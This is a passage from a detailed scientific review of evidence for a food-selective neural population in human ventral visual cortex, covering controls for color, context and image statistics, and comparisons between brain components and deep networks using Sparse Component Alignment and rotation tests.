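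The ratings show that "food" describes component 3 well, but they don't show that it is the best description. Khosla and colleagues tested several alternatives, including the warm colors and curved shapes common in the top pictures. *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher, 2024) later re-examined the question.

### Agreement with localizer maps

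The NSD includes a separate localizer scan for each person, with words, faces, places, bodies and objects. For each of the four familiar components, the map of voxel weights correlated highly with the localizer's t statistics for the same category. The weights came from photographs of cluttered everyday scenes and the t statistics from a conventional contrast. The two methods therefore locate these categories in similar parts of cortex, even with very different stimuli.

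The food component could not be checked this way because no one had thought to include food in the localizer. The food weights formed patches that varied considerably from person to person. To measure this, Khosla and colleagues aligned the eight brains and compared each person's map with the average of the other seven. The scene maps were the most similar across people, followed by the face and text maps, and the food and body maps were the least similar. The food component therefore varies more across people than the face or scene components, but it is not unusually variable compared with bodies, a category few researchers would doubt.

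The face weights were stronger in the right hemisphere and the text weights in the left, consistent with earlier work. The food weights were also stronger in the left, but not significantly (p = 0.06).

All five components had skewed weights, as in the sound study. The skew is weaker evidence here that the method suits the data, because the exponential prior already favors skewed weights.

### Discovery in four people and replication in four more

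Khosla and colleagues first found the five components in four of the eight people and hypothesized that the pathway contains a food-selective population. They registered this hypothesis and their methods on the Open Science Framework, a public archive with dated records, before repeating the analysis on the other four.

The same five components were the most consistent, and food again ranked third. The two groups' profiles correlated highly across the photographs that all eight people had seen. The components also appeared in each person separately, even though each had seen mostly different photographs.

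Registering the analysis in advance matters here because a factorization involves so many decisions. Researchers who could keep adjusting the number of components, the cutoff or the choice of voxels might produce a food component from noise, but they had no such freedom with the second group. The replication therefore makes a fluke in the first four brains very unlikely. However, both groups had the same scanner, task and algorithm, and saw photographs from the same collection. As with the music component, the replication cannot show whether the algorithm distorts the profiles.

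### How much of the pathway the components describe

Khosla and colleagues call the five selectivities dominant features of the ventral visual pathway because they emerged from an analysis that was not designed to find them. The components from the first four people accounted for about 50% of the replicable variance in the second four. Replicable variance is the variation in responses between photographs that recurs when people see the photographs again. This is a good result for five profiles applied to new brains, and it answers Kanwisher's worry that the known categories might be minor features.

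The figure covers only voxels with a reliability above 0.3, which were about 46% of the ventral voxels in the second group. Even in these voxels, the components leave half of the replicable variance unexplained. The rest might come from finer distinctions within categories, responses that differ between people, or visual properties unrelated to categories. In the sound study, six components explained over 80% of the corresponding variance, but that study fitted the components to the same people and used only 165 sounds, so the two percentages are not comparable.

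Vul and colleagues, whose method also looked for profiles shared by many voxels, had already warned that the pathway could contain many other voxels, each with its own profile. The pattern of responses across these voxels might represent an object's identity or shape, and neither clustering nor a few shared components would reveal this.

None of the five components matched the selectivity that other researchers had proposed for animals, tools, small objects, or stubby or spiky shapes, though many of the photographs showed animals. Khosla and colleagues suggest that the five components might explain some of the earlier findings better. For example, an apparent preference for animals could come from neurons that respond to faces and bodies. The missing components are only weak evidence for this, because a real population of selective neurons could have produced a component that missed the cutoff.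 Responses to tools and small objects may also lie mostly on the side of the brain, outside the region Khosla and colleagues analyzed.

### Food selectivity in the component and in raw voxels

Dilution would explain why the food component correlated more strongly with the food ratings (0.53 on average) than its top 1% of voxels did (0.41). Khosla and colleagues found this difference in all eight people (p < 0.0001). The ratings explain roughly 28% of the variance in the component's response and 17% of the variance in the voxels' response. For faces, the correlations for the component and its top voxels did not differ significantly (p = 0.42).

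Dilution is a better explanation than noise for most of the gap. Lower noise might explain part of it, because the program estimates a component from thousands of voxels, whereas the top 1% contains fewer than a hundred. But the face component should have gained from lower noise too, and it did not.

The voxels with the highest weights on the food component are not necessarily the most food-selective ones, but in the conference version, Khosla and colleagues calculated the correlation for every voxel in the ventral region. None came close to the component's food selectivity in any of the eight people. Noise is a bigger problem in that comparison, because it weakens the correlation of a single voxel more than that of an average. Still, the two comparisons have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

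Pooling responses within a voxel dilutes food selectivity but does not hide it completely. In *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) found two food-selective regions using large-scale fMRI in eight people, and they credit the sensitivity of modern experimental designs and statistics. Pooling may therefore be only part of the reason earlier studies missed food, since those studies also had far less data per person and far fewer pictures. The raw voxels are enough to show that a response favoring food exists. The factorization is needed for the stronger claim that some neurons in those voxels are much more selective than the voxels themselves, and that claim depends on whether NMF has unmixed the voxel responses correctly.

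## Whether the food component responds to food

Photographs of food often have warm colors and rounded shapes, and people tend to take them from close up, at a table, with plates and cutlery in view. Neurons tuned to any of these features would also respond more to pictures that raters score highly for food. Khosla and colleagues tested many such explanations, mostly with the same scans that had produced the component. Later experiments used new participants, and one experiment found no preference for food once the researchers removed its surroundings.

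### Color, shape and texture

Khosla and colleagues computed several visual measures for the 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. Five described color: saturation, brightness, colorfulness, redness and object-color probability. Object-color probability is how often a color belongs to an object rather than the background in a separate collection of over 20,000 photographs, and it tends to be higher for warm colors. They also measured how curved the edges in each photograph were, and used entropy, the unpredictability of its gray levels, as a rough measure of texture.

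Food ratings correlated with the component more strongly than any of these measures did. To see whether food mattered beyond them, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which removes whatever a third variable predicts from both of the others. For a single visual measure v, the partial correlation between the food ratings f and the component's response c is

(r_fc − r_fv r_cv) / √((1 − r_fv²)(1 − r_cv²))

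where each r is an ordinary correlation. If food and the component correlate at 0.6, and each correlates with color at 0.3, the partial correlation is still 0.56. Color could bring it down to zero only if its own two correlations multiplied to 0.6, for example if both were 0.77.

Food still correlated with the component at 0.58 after the effects of the visual measures were removed, accounting for about 34% of the remaining variance. Object-color probability correlated with it at only 0.16 after the effect of food was removed, or about 3% of the remaining variance.

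A partial correlation controls only for what the measures capture, and entropy captures very little of texture. Entropy depends on how many pixels have each shade of gray, not on where they are, so shuffling the pixels in a picture of a pizza would not change its entropy.

Khosla and colleagues controlled for texture better with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They paired food photographs with non-food photographs that produced similar activity in the network's last convolutional layer, which represents fairly complex features and their locations. This also tests whether combinations of features, such as red and round, explain the response. They found 20 to 40 pairs per person, and the activity patterns within a pair had a mean correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.16 between one food picture and another. The component responded more to the food picture in every person (p < 0.01 for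 each). Pictures with a correlation of 0.55 can still differ visually in many ways, so this result makes a simple visual explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

They also tested whether warm color, rather than food, could explain the response. For each person, they compared 50 food pictures from the coolest 15% of the photographs with non-food pictures from the warmest 15%. The component responded more to the cool food pictures in all eight people (p < 0.001 for each). Because a picture can be cool overall but contain warm-colored food, such as an orange carrot, they repeated the test using only the color of the food itself and got the same result.

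The researchers also tested whether only certain kinds of food drive the component. They picked 50 food and 50 non-food pictures that were as different from one another as possible. A simple classifier using AlexNet's features was at most 53% correct at telling the two sets apart, but the component still responded more to food. The classifier's failure is not very surprising, since it had only 100 very dissimilar pictures to learn from. The higher response to such varied food is the more useful finding, because it shows that the component does not respond only to one kind of food, such as pizza.

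### Color-biased cortex

Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2023), in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, studied the same cortex but started from color. Using the NSD, they correlated each voxel's response with the average color saturation of the photographs, correcting for brightness. The voxels that responded more to saturated pictures formed two streams, which start in V4, a visual area thought to specialize in color, and pass on either side of the fusiform face area. The food component's largest weights are also on either side of the fusiform face area.

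They then predicted the average response of each stream from six measures: saturation, color warmth, brightness, entropy, the number of pixels showing food, and the number showing circular objects. Food was the strongest predictor in both streams, in both hemispheres and in all eight people. This is good evidence against a pure color explanation, because the researchers had selected the cortex for its response to color, which gave color an advantage. But the six measures together explained only 11% to 15% of the variance on average, and the rest includes noise.

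Pennock and colleagues compared food and non-food pictures with matching distributions of color saturation, and found that both food and saturation raised the response in every stream and person. The mean F statistic was 309 for food and 59 for saturation, so food accounted for roughly five times as much variance. Circular objects had no consistent independent effect. The researchers describe the streams as food-selective but color-biased.

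These results don't show that single neurons respond to both food and color, because separate food and color neurons could share voxels. There is no separate patch of color voxels, since food was the strongest predictor in 69% to 92% of individual voxels, depending on the stream, and saturation in at most 7%. The food component may still correlate with color because its neurons respond weakly to color, or because the factorization didn't fully remove the color neurons.

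It is also unclear which preference came first. Earlier researchers had found color-biased patches along the medial stream in an experiment with no pictures of food. Khosla and colleagues suggest that food selectivity may develop in cortex that already responds more to warm colors, though they also consider that the color preference may be a by-product of food selectivity. Color is useful for recognizing food. They cite a patient with cortical color blindness who could recognize peas and bananas by size and shape but thought that an omelette looked like meat. They also cite experiments in which preschool children and monkeys relied more on color than on shape when generalizing across foods, and more on shape for other objects.

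The component might also respond to food because food interests people, and attention can raise responses in visual cortex. Khosla and colleagues found no significant correlation between the component and ratings of how pleasant or arousing the pictures were, but they had ratings for only 100 pictures and could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.2. Pennock and colleagues add that bears and stop signs, which also attract attention, did not produce especially high responses. Jain and colleagues make a similar point about faces and bodies. Attention therefore probably doesn't explain much of the preference, although none of these studies manipulated it.

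### The mix of photographs

A factorization might return a food component just because the NSD contains many pictures of food. To test this, Khosla and colleagues selected equal numbers of pictures from nine categories: faces, food, clocks, airplanes, elephants, giraffes, horses, trucks and motorcycles. Each of the first four people had between 182 and 207 pictures per category. They chose food pictures that differed as much as possible from one another, which made food one of the most varied categories. They then factorized the responses again.

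The BIC now favored seven components instead of 20. In each person, one component was selective for faces and another for food, and none was nearly as selective for any of the other seven categories. So having many similar pictures of a category is not enough to produce a component for it.

This rules out frequency as an explanation, but it is a weak test of what the component responds to. Of the nine categories, only food is typically photographed on a table, while animals and vehicles appear mostly outdoors. A neural population that responded to laid tables would therefore have produced the same "food" component.

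Whether a food component appears also depends on which part of cortex is analyzed. The same factorization produced no food component in early visual areas or in the visual pathways along the side and top of the brain, even though the people had seen the same pictures, so the pictures alone don't create one. But Pennock and colleagues, using ordinary voxel comparisons, found stronger responses to food elsewhere, in parts of parietal cortex and in the insula, a region involved in taste.

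Khosla and colleagues also looked for the component in BOLD5000, a public dataset of four people who each viewed several thousand photographs, most of them only once. Three of the four had seen the 1,000 pictures shared by the first NSD group, and the fourth had seen 594 of them. For each person, they found the non-negative combination of voxels that best reproduced the component's known responses to these pictures, much as Norman-Haignere and McDermott had done for the sound components. They then tested the combination on COCO photographs that no one in the NSD had seen, and it responded more to food. The same procedure did not produce food selectivity in other parts of visual cortex, so fitting the weights does not automatically produce it.

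This shows that the response generalizes to new people and another scanner. It doesn't show that a factorization would discover food in BOLD5000, because the researchers supplied the food profile. It also doesn't test isolated food, because Khosla and colleagues used only the COCO photographs, which show food in everyday scenes. Jain and colleagues cite it as a replication with pictures that mostly show food alone. BOLD5000 does include such pictures, from ImageNet, but they weren't part of this test.

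### Predictions for 1.2 million pictures

The NSD contains only a small sample of possible pictures, and some non-food picture outside it might drive the component more strongly than food does. Khosla and colleagues searched for such pictures with an encoding model. They passed photographs through CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and used regression to predict the component's response from the activity of one layer. They fitted the model to the second group of four people and tested it on the first group, with pictures left out of the fit. The predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.83.

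They then ran the model on all 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted responses all showed food. When they converted the pictures to grayscale, the top 1,000 were again all food, and the predictions for the color and grayscale versions correlated at 0.98.

The model also predicted a higher response to food in the food and non-food textures that had led Downing and Kanwisher to reject food selectivity in 1999. It made the same prediction for 12 hand-picked pairs of look-alikes, such as a banana and a yellow crescent moon, and for grayscale versions of both sets. (The paper describes paired tests, but its p values fit unpaired ones. The differences are significant either way.)

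All of these are predictions, because no one in the study saw the ImageNet pictures, the textures or the look-alikes in a scanner. The screening is useful because it could have turned up a surprising non-food picture worth testing, but it found none. However, the top 1,000 pictures make up less than 0.1% of the collection and are fewer than an average ImageNet category contains, so they are weak evidence of how the component responds to food in general.

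The model could also be wrong about food in unfamiliar settings, because it was trained on photographs in which food nearly always appears in a scene. If CLIP has features that respond to food in any setting, the regression can use them to predict a strong response to an apple on a white background, even if the neurons respond only to an apple in a bowl on a table. The prediction for grayscale pictures later held up in real scans, but measurements of isolated food were less favorable.

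### Scans of new people

Khosla et al., Pennock et al., and Jain et al. found food selectivity at about the same time, but all three started with the same eight people in the NSD. Their agreement makes an error in any one analysis unlikely, but it is not a replication in the usual sense, because a peculiarity of these people or photographs would affect all three.

In their first experiment, Jain and colleagues labeled the 1,000 shared photographs by hand for location, content and distance, and compared the effect of food with those of all the other labels. They found two food-selective strips beside the fusiform face area. The strips remained when the researchers removed either pictures taken at arm's length or close-ups, so a preference for a particular viewing distance does not explain them.

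In their second experiment, which is independent of the NSD, they scanned four new people with a food localizer. Its food pictures were 82 ready-made cutouts of different foods, which they converted to grayscale and placed on scrambled backgrounds. The localizer also included pictures of faces, bodies, houses and words. All four people had a region next to the fusiform face area that responded significantly more to food than to the other categories. The region's position varied between people, which may be one reason earlier studies that averaged across people missed it.

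This experiment used no color, so color can't be necessary for the response. Jain and colleagues also conclude that surroundings are not a major cause of it. That conclusion is weaker because the comparison included no ordinary objects, so cortex that responds to cups, shoes and apples alike, and less to faces, bodies, houses and words, would also pass the test.

### Food without its surroundings

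Fang and colleagues, including two of the researchers who discovered the component, ran a test with the missing comparison. They scanned six new people and first located the component using 50 NSD pictures. The component's responses to these pictures were already known, so they gave a high weight to voxels whose responses rose and fell in the same way.

The researchers chose the 50 pictures to make the weights as precise as possible. If r is the component's known response to a picture, r̄ is its mean over the set, and σ² is the noise variance, the variance of a simple least-squares weight is

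σ² / Σ(r − r̄)²

The most informative pictures are therefore those that produce a very strong response from the component or almost none. The researchers kept the weights fixed and calculated the component's response to new pictures, much as in the tests of the music component.

Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, also compared isolated food with other objects, but did not use the component. They suspected that food and tools activate the same cortex because people pick up and use both. Twenty people saw grayscale images of objects without backgrounds, including foods usually eaten by hand, several kinds of tools, other objects that people handle, and animals.

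The table compares the experiments that used people outside the NSD.

| Study | People | How the food appeared | Compared with | Response to food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla and colleagues, using BOLD5000 | 4 | In everyday scenes | Other everyday scenes | Higher |
| Jain and colleagues | 4 | Grayscale, on scrambled backgrounds | Faces, bodies, houses and words | Higher |
| Ritchie and colleagues | 20 | Grayscale, without backgrounds | Animals | Higher |
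| Ritchie and colleagues | 20 | Grayscale, without backgrounds | Tools and other objects | Lower in the ventral tool area |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | In NSD photographs not used to locate the component | Other NSD photographs | Higher, and very similar in grayscale |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | In scenes within reach, such as tabletops | Similar scenes without food | Higher, but by less |
| Fang and colleagues | 6 | Cut out on a white background | Cut-out objects other than food | No higher |

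Jain and Fang both tested isolated food, and their results probably appear to conflict largely because they compared it with different things. Food can produce a higher response than faces, bodies, houses and words without producing a higher one than other objects. The experiments also used different backgrounds and measured the response differently. Jain and colleagues looked for voxels that responded more to isolated food, whereas Fang and colleagues tested whether a component defined from responses to everyday scenes also responded more to isolated food.

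Ritchie and colleagues' findings fit this explanation. In the ventral tool area, isolated food produced a higher response than animals (t(17) = 7.24, p < 0.001) but a lower one than every group of tools and other objects (p ≤ 0.007). They conclude that food selectivity may reflect how we handle food rather than a separate category. This conclusion is too strong, because they defined the area by its preference for tools over animals, which favored tools in the comparison. On average, only about 36% of the ventral voxels that preferred either food or tools to animals preferred both, so there could still be neurons more specific to food.

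The NSD also provides some evidence against the handling explanation. COCO's labels include scissors and cutlery, but Pennock and colleagues found that the categories with the highest responses were all foods. When they removed pictures containing food, no clear pattern remained among the other categories. But tools are often small and inconspicuous in these photographs, so a moderate response to them would be easy to miss.

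Fang and colleagues' result for isolated food has several possible explanations, because their abstract reports the difference between the responses to food and other objects but not the size of either response. If both responses were low, the neurons may respond strongly to food only when it is in a scene. If both were high, the neurons may respond strongly to any isolated object, and may respond more to food than to other objects only in cluttered photographs.

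The experiment may also have missed a real difference, since it tested only six people. The results come from a conference poster whose abstract gives no effect sizes. Poorly estimated weights are a less likely explanation, because the same weights produced a clear preference for food in the other pictures.

A third possibility is that the component blends food neurons with neurons that respond to the usual surroundings of food. A factorization has little information to separate the two groups when photographs nearly always show food and those surroundings together. If half of the component's preference came from food neurons and half from neurons that respond to laid tables, removing the table would halve the preference, not eliminate it. Blending could therefore explain the weaker result for tabletops, but it would explain the result for isolated food only if the remaining preference was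 too small to detect.

### What "food-selective" can still mean

In everyday photographs, the component responds more to food than to anything else researchers have compared it with. This holds in new people, for new pictures and without color, so it is unlikely to be an accident of the NSD scans or a response to warm colors. The tabletop result is also evidence that the component doesn't respond to surroundings alone, since food raised the response even when the pictures with and without food both showed scenes within reach.

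Khosla and colleagues concluded that the component responds to "food per se". If so, it should respond more strongly to an isolated banana than to an isolated shoe, but Fang and colleagues found no such difference. They suggest that its selectivity may depend on the surrounding context. A response to food as part of a scene would fit their results better, although only one short report so far supports a role for context.

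The maps for the four familiar categories (faces, places, bodies and words) agreed with localizer scans that used simpler pictures, so the evidence for those selectivities doesn't come only from everyday scenes. But the only localizer that showed a clear preference for food included no ordinary objects for comparison.

The food's surroundings also affect how this cortex responds to pictures of food. Jain and colleagues analyzed responses to food pictures within the food-selective strips and found three main patterns. The largest explained 34% of the variance and seemed to follow how prominent the food was. The second (13%) separated close-ups from wider views of places with food, and the third (11%) separated meals with few people from social ones. The researchers warn that responses from neighboring face and body regions might contribute to these patterns, but the first two remained when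 they removed pictures of people.

Three of those researchers have since proposed a theory in which color, social cues and the actions of eating contribute to food selectivity. According to Williams, in *Researchers Propose Framework To Identify Food Selectivity Origins in the Brain*, food in context produces additional responses compared with food alone. This is easier to reconcile with Fang and colleagues' findings than the earlier claim that context matters little, but it still assumes that food alone produces some response.

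To decide between these explanations, an experiment would need to show the same foods and objects both in scenes and alone, and report the size of every response. *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex* (Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues, 2025) investigates which object properties underlie the preference. *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* (Bao and Gong, 2025) addresses the lack of an animal model, which has prevented researchers from studying individual neurons in food-selective regions. Recordings from such neurons could show whether any prefer isolated food to other objects, without relying on a factorization to separate their responses.

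## The same factorization in other visual pathways and in deep networks

Khosla and colleagues found no food component when they factorized responses from areas in the other two visual pathways, the lateral and the dorsal. The lateral pathway, on the side of the brain, processes motion and social information, and the dorsal pathway, toward the top, guides actions such as reaching. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) examined which components the factorization does find in these pathways.

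They also wanted to explain why deep networks trained only to name the objects in photographs predict responses in all three pathways about equally well, even though the pathways have such different functions. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, from 2016, had already matched the layers of one such network to successive stages of both the ventral and dorsal pathways. Marvi and colleagues suspected that the usual ways of comparing brains and networks were hiding a difference.

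### Components in the lateral and dorsal pathways

They used the four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset who had 10,000 usable photographs each, and factorized each pathway separately. They followed the food study's procedure, again with 20 components per person, and studied only the components that were consistent across people. They report similar results with 10 to 30 components.

To test their names for the components, the researchers recruited 125 online raters. Each rater saw 250 of the 1,000 shared photographs and answered the same question about each one on a scale from 1 to 7. Depending on the question, raters judged how much motion was occurring, how prominent hands and hand actions were, whether one could reach the contents by moving only one's arms, to what extent the picture showed a place, or how prominent groups of interacting people were. For faces, bodies, text and food,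 the researchers reused ratings from the food study.

| Pathway | Components, with the correlation between response and rating |
|---|---|
| Ventral | Faces 0.80, bodies 0.70, scenes 0.63, food 0.60, text 0.44 |
| Lateral | Implied motion 0.66, group interactions 0.45, hand actions 0.45, reachable spaces 0.31, scenes 0.30 |
| Dorsal | Implied motion 0.43, scenes 0.39 |

The ventral result adds little evidence for the five familiar components, because it comes from the same scans and nearly the same analysis as before. The lateral components are new, and they fit the view that this pathway processes what people are doing. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) supports that view using a different method, tracing a lateral-dorsal route tuned to biological and social content.

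The names of the lateral components are less certain than those of the ventral ones. Motion ratings explain about 44% of the variance in the motion component, but the ratings for reachable spaces and scenes each explain only about a tenth of the variance in their components. The categories also overlap, since a photograph of people playing frisbee shows motion, hands and a group, and a component that responds to it could correlate with all three ratings. The food component matched its ratings well but showed no preference for food cut out of its surroundings, so the lateral components would need similar tests with controlled pictures.

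The names for the dorsal components are weaker still. Marvi and colleagues list scenes and implied motion in their results but scenes and group interactions in their discussion, and in the abstract they call the dorsal components less interpretable. The experiment may not have engaged this pathway much, since the task was to recognize photographs rather than reach for anything. They agree that fully describing the lateral and dorsal pathways would take more varied stimuli and tasks.

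### Why common comparisons ignore a rotation

Researchers usually compare a network with the brain in one of two ways. In a linear encoding model, they predict each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the responses of the network's units. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), they measure how much the responses to each pair of pictures differ, once in the brain and once in the network, and correlate the two lists of differences.

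Neither method depends on what the individual units respond to. Let X be a network's responses, with a row for each picture and a column for each unit, and let Q be a rotation, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. XQ is then a second network whose units are mixtures of the first network's units. If weights B predict the voxels from X, then weights QᵀB make exactly the same predictions from XQ:

(XQ)(QᵀB) = XB

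The differences between pictures also stay the same, because the distances between rows depend only on the products of those rows:

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ

If one unit responds 1 to faces and 0 to food, and another does the reverse, a 45-degree rotation produces one unit that responds 0.71 to both and another that responds −0.71 to faces and 0.71 to food. Neither new unit responds only to faces. But the distance between a face picture and a food picture is still 1.41, and 0.71 times the first new unit minus 0.71 times the second recovers the original face unit's responses. An encoding model and RSA would therefore each give the original and rotated networks the same score, even though only the original has a face-selective unit.

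(The match is exact when RSA uses ordinary distances. Marvi and colleagues used correlations between response patterns, which a rotation can change somewhat because it changes each pattern's average across units.)

This rotation changes the responses of the units themselves, unlike the rotation of components in the sound study, so an experimenter who recorded the units would notice it immediately. The comparison discards this information even though it is in the data.

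That is sensible if another brain area can read out any weighted sum of its inputs, because the rotation then makes no difference to it. But Marvi and colleagues argue that real neurons connect to only a small share of the neurons in another area, so it matters whether a few cells carry the information or all of them do. Flexible comparisons may also fail to identify the more human-like model, even with massive amounts of data, as *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) demonstrates for human behavior.

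### Sparse Component Alignment

Marvi and colleagues devised a comparison that does depend on the axes, called Sparse Component Alignment (SCA). It has four steps.

1. Factorize the responses of each system, brain or network, to the same pictures.
2. For each pair of pictures, write 1 if both produce their highest response in the same component, and 0 otherwise.
3. Repeat for all 50 runs and average, which gives the share of runs in which the two pictures had the same top component.
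4. Correlate the averages from one system with those from the other, over all pairs of pictures.

Suppose there are four pictures: a woman's face (A), a man's face (B), a pizza (C) and a man eating pizza (D). In the first run on cortex, picture D drives the face component most, and in the second it drives the food component most. Network 1 always groups the two faces together (A with B) and the two pizza pictures together (C with D). Network 2 groups the pictures by background color, A with C and B with D.

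| Pair | Cortex, run 1 | Cortex, run 2 | Cortex, average | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The averages for cortex correlate with Network 1 at 0.69 and with Network 2 at −0.34. The method compares only pairs of pictures, so it doesn't require deciding which network component corresponds to the face component in cortex.

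SCA discards everything below the top component. If picture D always drove the face component slightly more than the food component, SCA would ignore its food response and treat D just like a portrait. The choice of top component also depends on the components' arbitrary scale, since doubling a component's profile and halving its weights would make it the top component for more pictures. The priors in Bayesian NMF limit the scale but don't give it any biological meaning. Any of the 20 components can be the top one for a picture, including those too inconsistent between people for the researchers to interpret.

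### Simulations

Marvi and colleagues first checked whether the factorization could recover components planted in artificial data. They multiplied a matrix of component responses by a matrix of mixing weights, added a little noise, and tried four methods on the result. The methods that favor sparse solutions recovered the planted components best, and Bayesian NMF was the only one to infer sparsity in both matrices. (The paper describes the planted matrices as sparse but also reports that their entries came from a uniform distribution, which would not make them sparse without a further step.) The test shows that the method works on data that fit its assumptions, which is necessary but gives little evidence about cortex.

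They then rotated the artificial data by small angles, between about 2 and 9 degrees, in a growing number of planes. SCA scores between the original and rotated data fell as the angle or the number of planes increased, while RSA scores remained high. Some of the drop in SCA scores could be because rotation can make non-negative responses negative, and NMF is less suited to data with negative values, whatever their axes.

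### Networks compared with the three pathways

The researchers tested six trained networks and one untrained one. The trained networks covered three designs: AlexNet; ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network; and a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches. Some learned from ImageNet's category labels and others from the pictures alone. The results were similar for all six trained networks, and the paper gives numbers for AlexNet.

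| Measure | Ventral | Lateral | Dorsal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear encoding, trained | 0.180 | 0.179 | 0.232 |
| Linear encoding, untrained | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.120 |
| RSA, trained | 0.347 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| SCA, trained | 0.187 | 0.047 | 0.058 |

AlexNet fits the dorsal pathway best when the comparison uses linear encoding, although it was trained only to recognize objects. With SCA, it fits the ventral pathway three to four times as well as the other two, and its scores for those two are close to the untrained network's. Later layers fit the ventral pathway better than earlier ones. Marvi and colleagues conclude that these networks share axes of tuning with the ventral pathway, perhaps because both reflect regularities in still images. They suggest that networks trained on video might fit the lateral pathway better.

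The ranking of the pathways is more convincing than the explanation for it. RSA, a standard measure, already put the ventral pathway ahead by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7, and SCA makes that difference clearer. The researchers also tested for shared axes more directly by matching each brain component to one network component and averaging the correlations. The average was modest for all three pathways, but it should have been high for the ventral pathway if the networks had close counterparts of its components. SCA may instead show that networks and ventral cortex sort photographs into similar groups, which they could do with rather different response profiles. Lower scores in the other pathways might also partly reflect less stable factorizations, since fewer dorsal components had a clear interpretation.

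*Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) also supports the idea that object-trained networks miss information about action. It compared how networks and cortex represent particular changes between objects, such as from inanimate to animate. Animacy had the lowest mismatch of the six main properties in all five people, averaging 0.39 on a scale relative to shuffled data. The mismatch was about 0.73 for whether people hold or ride an object.

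### Whether brains and networks share preferred axes

A rotation matters only if a system's own axes are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the units of a network a privileged basis when something in the network favors features lining up with single units, even if the features don't actually do so. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) still questioned whether networks had such a basis or whether any other set of axes would work equally well.

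One can test this by matching units. For each unit j in one system, find the unit m(j) in the other whose responses correlate with it most, then measure the correlation on new pictures:

s = (1/N) Σⱼ corr(x_m(j), yⱼ)

Here N is the number of units being matched. The next step is to rotate the second system at random, match again and recompute s. If the original axes were arbitrary, s would stay about the same. If s drops, the two systems share some of their axes.

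Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that this score is flawed because a very large network contains a good match for almost anything. In their example, two networks of three units have nothing in common, yet both perfectly match a third network of six units. They propose giving each system the same total weight, divided equally among its units, and requiring each unit to distribute all of its weight among units in the other system. Units without a counterpart then lower the score. With this measure, they found that single-unit tuning agreed above chance in deep layers of artificial and biological networks.

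Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the test to several brain systems and to networks trained on natural images or sounds. The axes aligned between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Faces and food have no biological importance to these networks, so the biological importance of a category cannot be the only cause of shared axes. They also report that the original axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than rotated ones.

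For voxels, such agreement is also some evidence about anatomy. If every voxel held a random blend of populations, we would have no reason to expect the voxels' own axes to match anything better than rotated axes do. Neurons with similar tuning must cluster enough for some voxels to show that tuning, as the skewed weights in the sound and food studies suggested.

The strength of the effect varies by system. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the rotation test on 12 language models. The average match between one model and the others fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after a random rotation, a small drop that occurred for every pair. The match with voxels in the human language network fell by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another, from starting correlations of only about 0.07. The researchers also searched for the rotation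 that would maximize the match, and it gave a better match than the original axes in every comparison. They report that the original axes come much closer to this optimum in sensory cortex and in convolutional networks for vision. Components for faces or speech may therefore be a poor guide to language cortex.

It is less clear why networks share axes. Most networks pass each unit's output through a nonlinear function separately, which treats the units differently from any rotated mixture of them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that when researchers built these functions around a different set of directions, the network's activity clustered around the new directions instead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) adds that the demands of the task can also produce shared axes. De Varda and colleagues found a weak preference for particular axes even in the part of a language model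 that has no such functions. This preference was close to zero before training and grew during it, so the architecture alone probably does not explain it.

A network can share axes with the brain and still have other features. Muzellec and Kar recorded from 288 sites in the object-recognition cortex of two macaques and reversed the usual comparison by testing whether neurons could predict a network's features, as Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026) describes. The networks predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons failed to predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's neurons could predict the other's, which makes a shortage of recording sites a less likely explanation. Larger networks did worse on the reverse test. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the features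 with a counterpart in the brain were better at predicting human behavior.

Recordings inside the human brain are similarly ambiguous. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* found that 41% of visually responsive channels in the left fusiform gyrus and 44% in the right followed an axis in a network's feature space. But the researchers found these axes by regression, which can pick any direction, so the result does not show that the channels resemble the network's own units.

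### Category selectivity in trained networks

Researchers found selective units in networks well before they compared axes. *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020) tested an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights on images of faces and 15 other categories, and some units in its last convolutional layer responded more strongly to faces. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites similar reports of units selective for number. A layer with thousands of units will contain some that happen to respond more strongly to almost any category, so a few selective units are weak evidence that a network is organized around that category.

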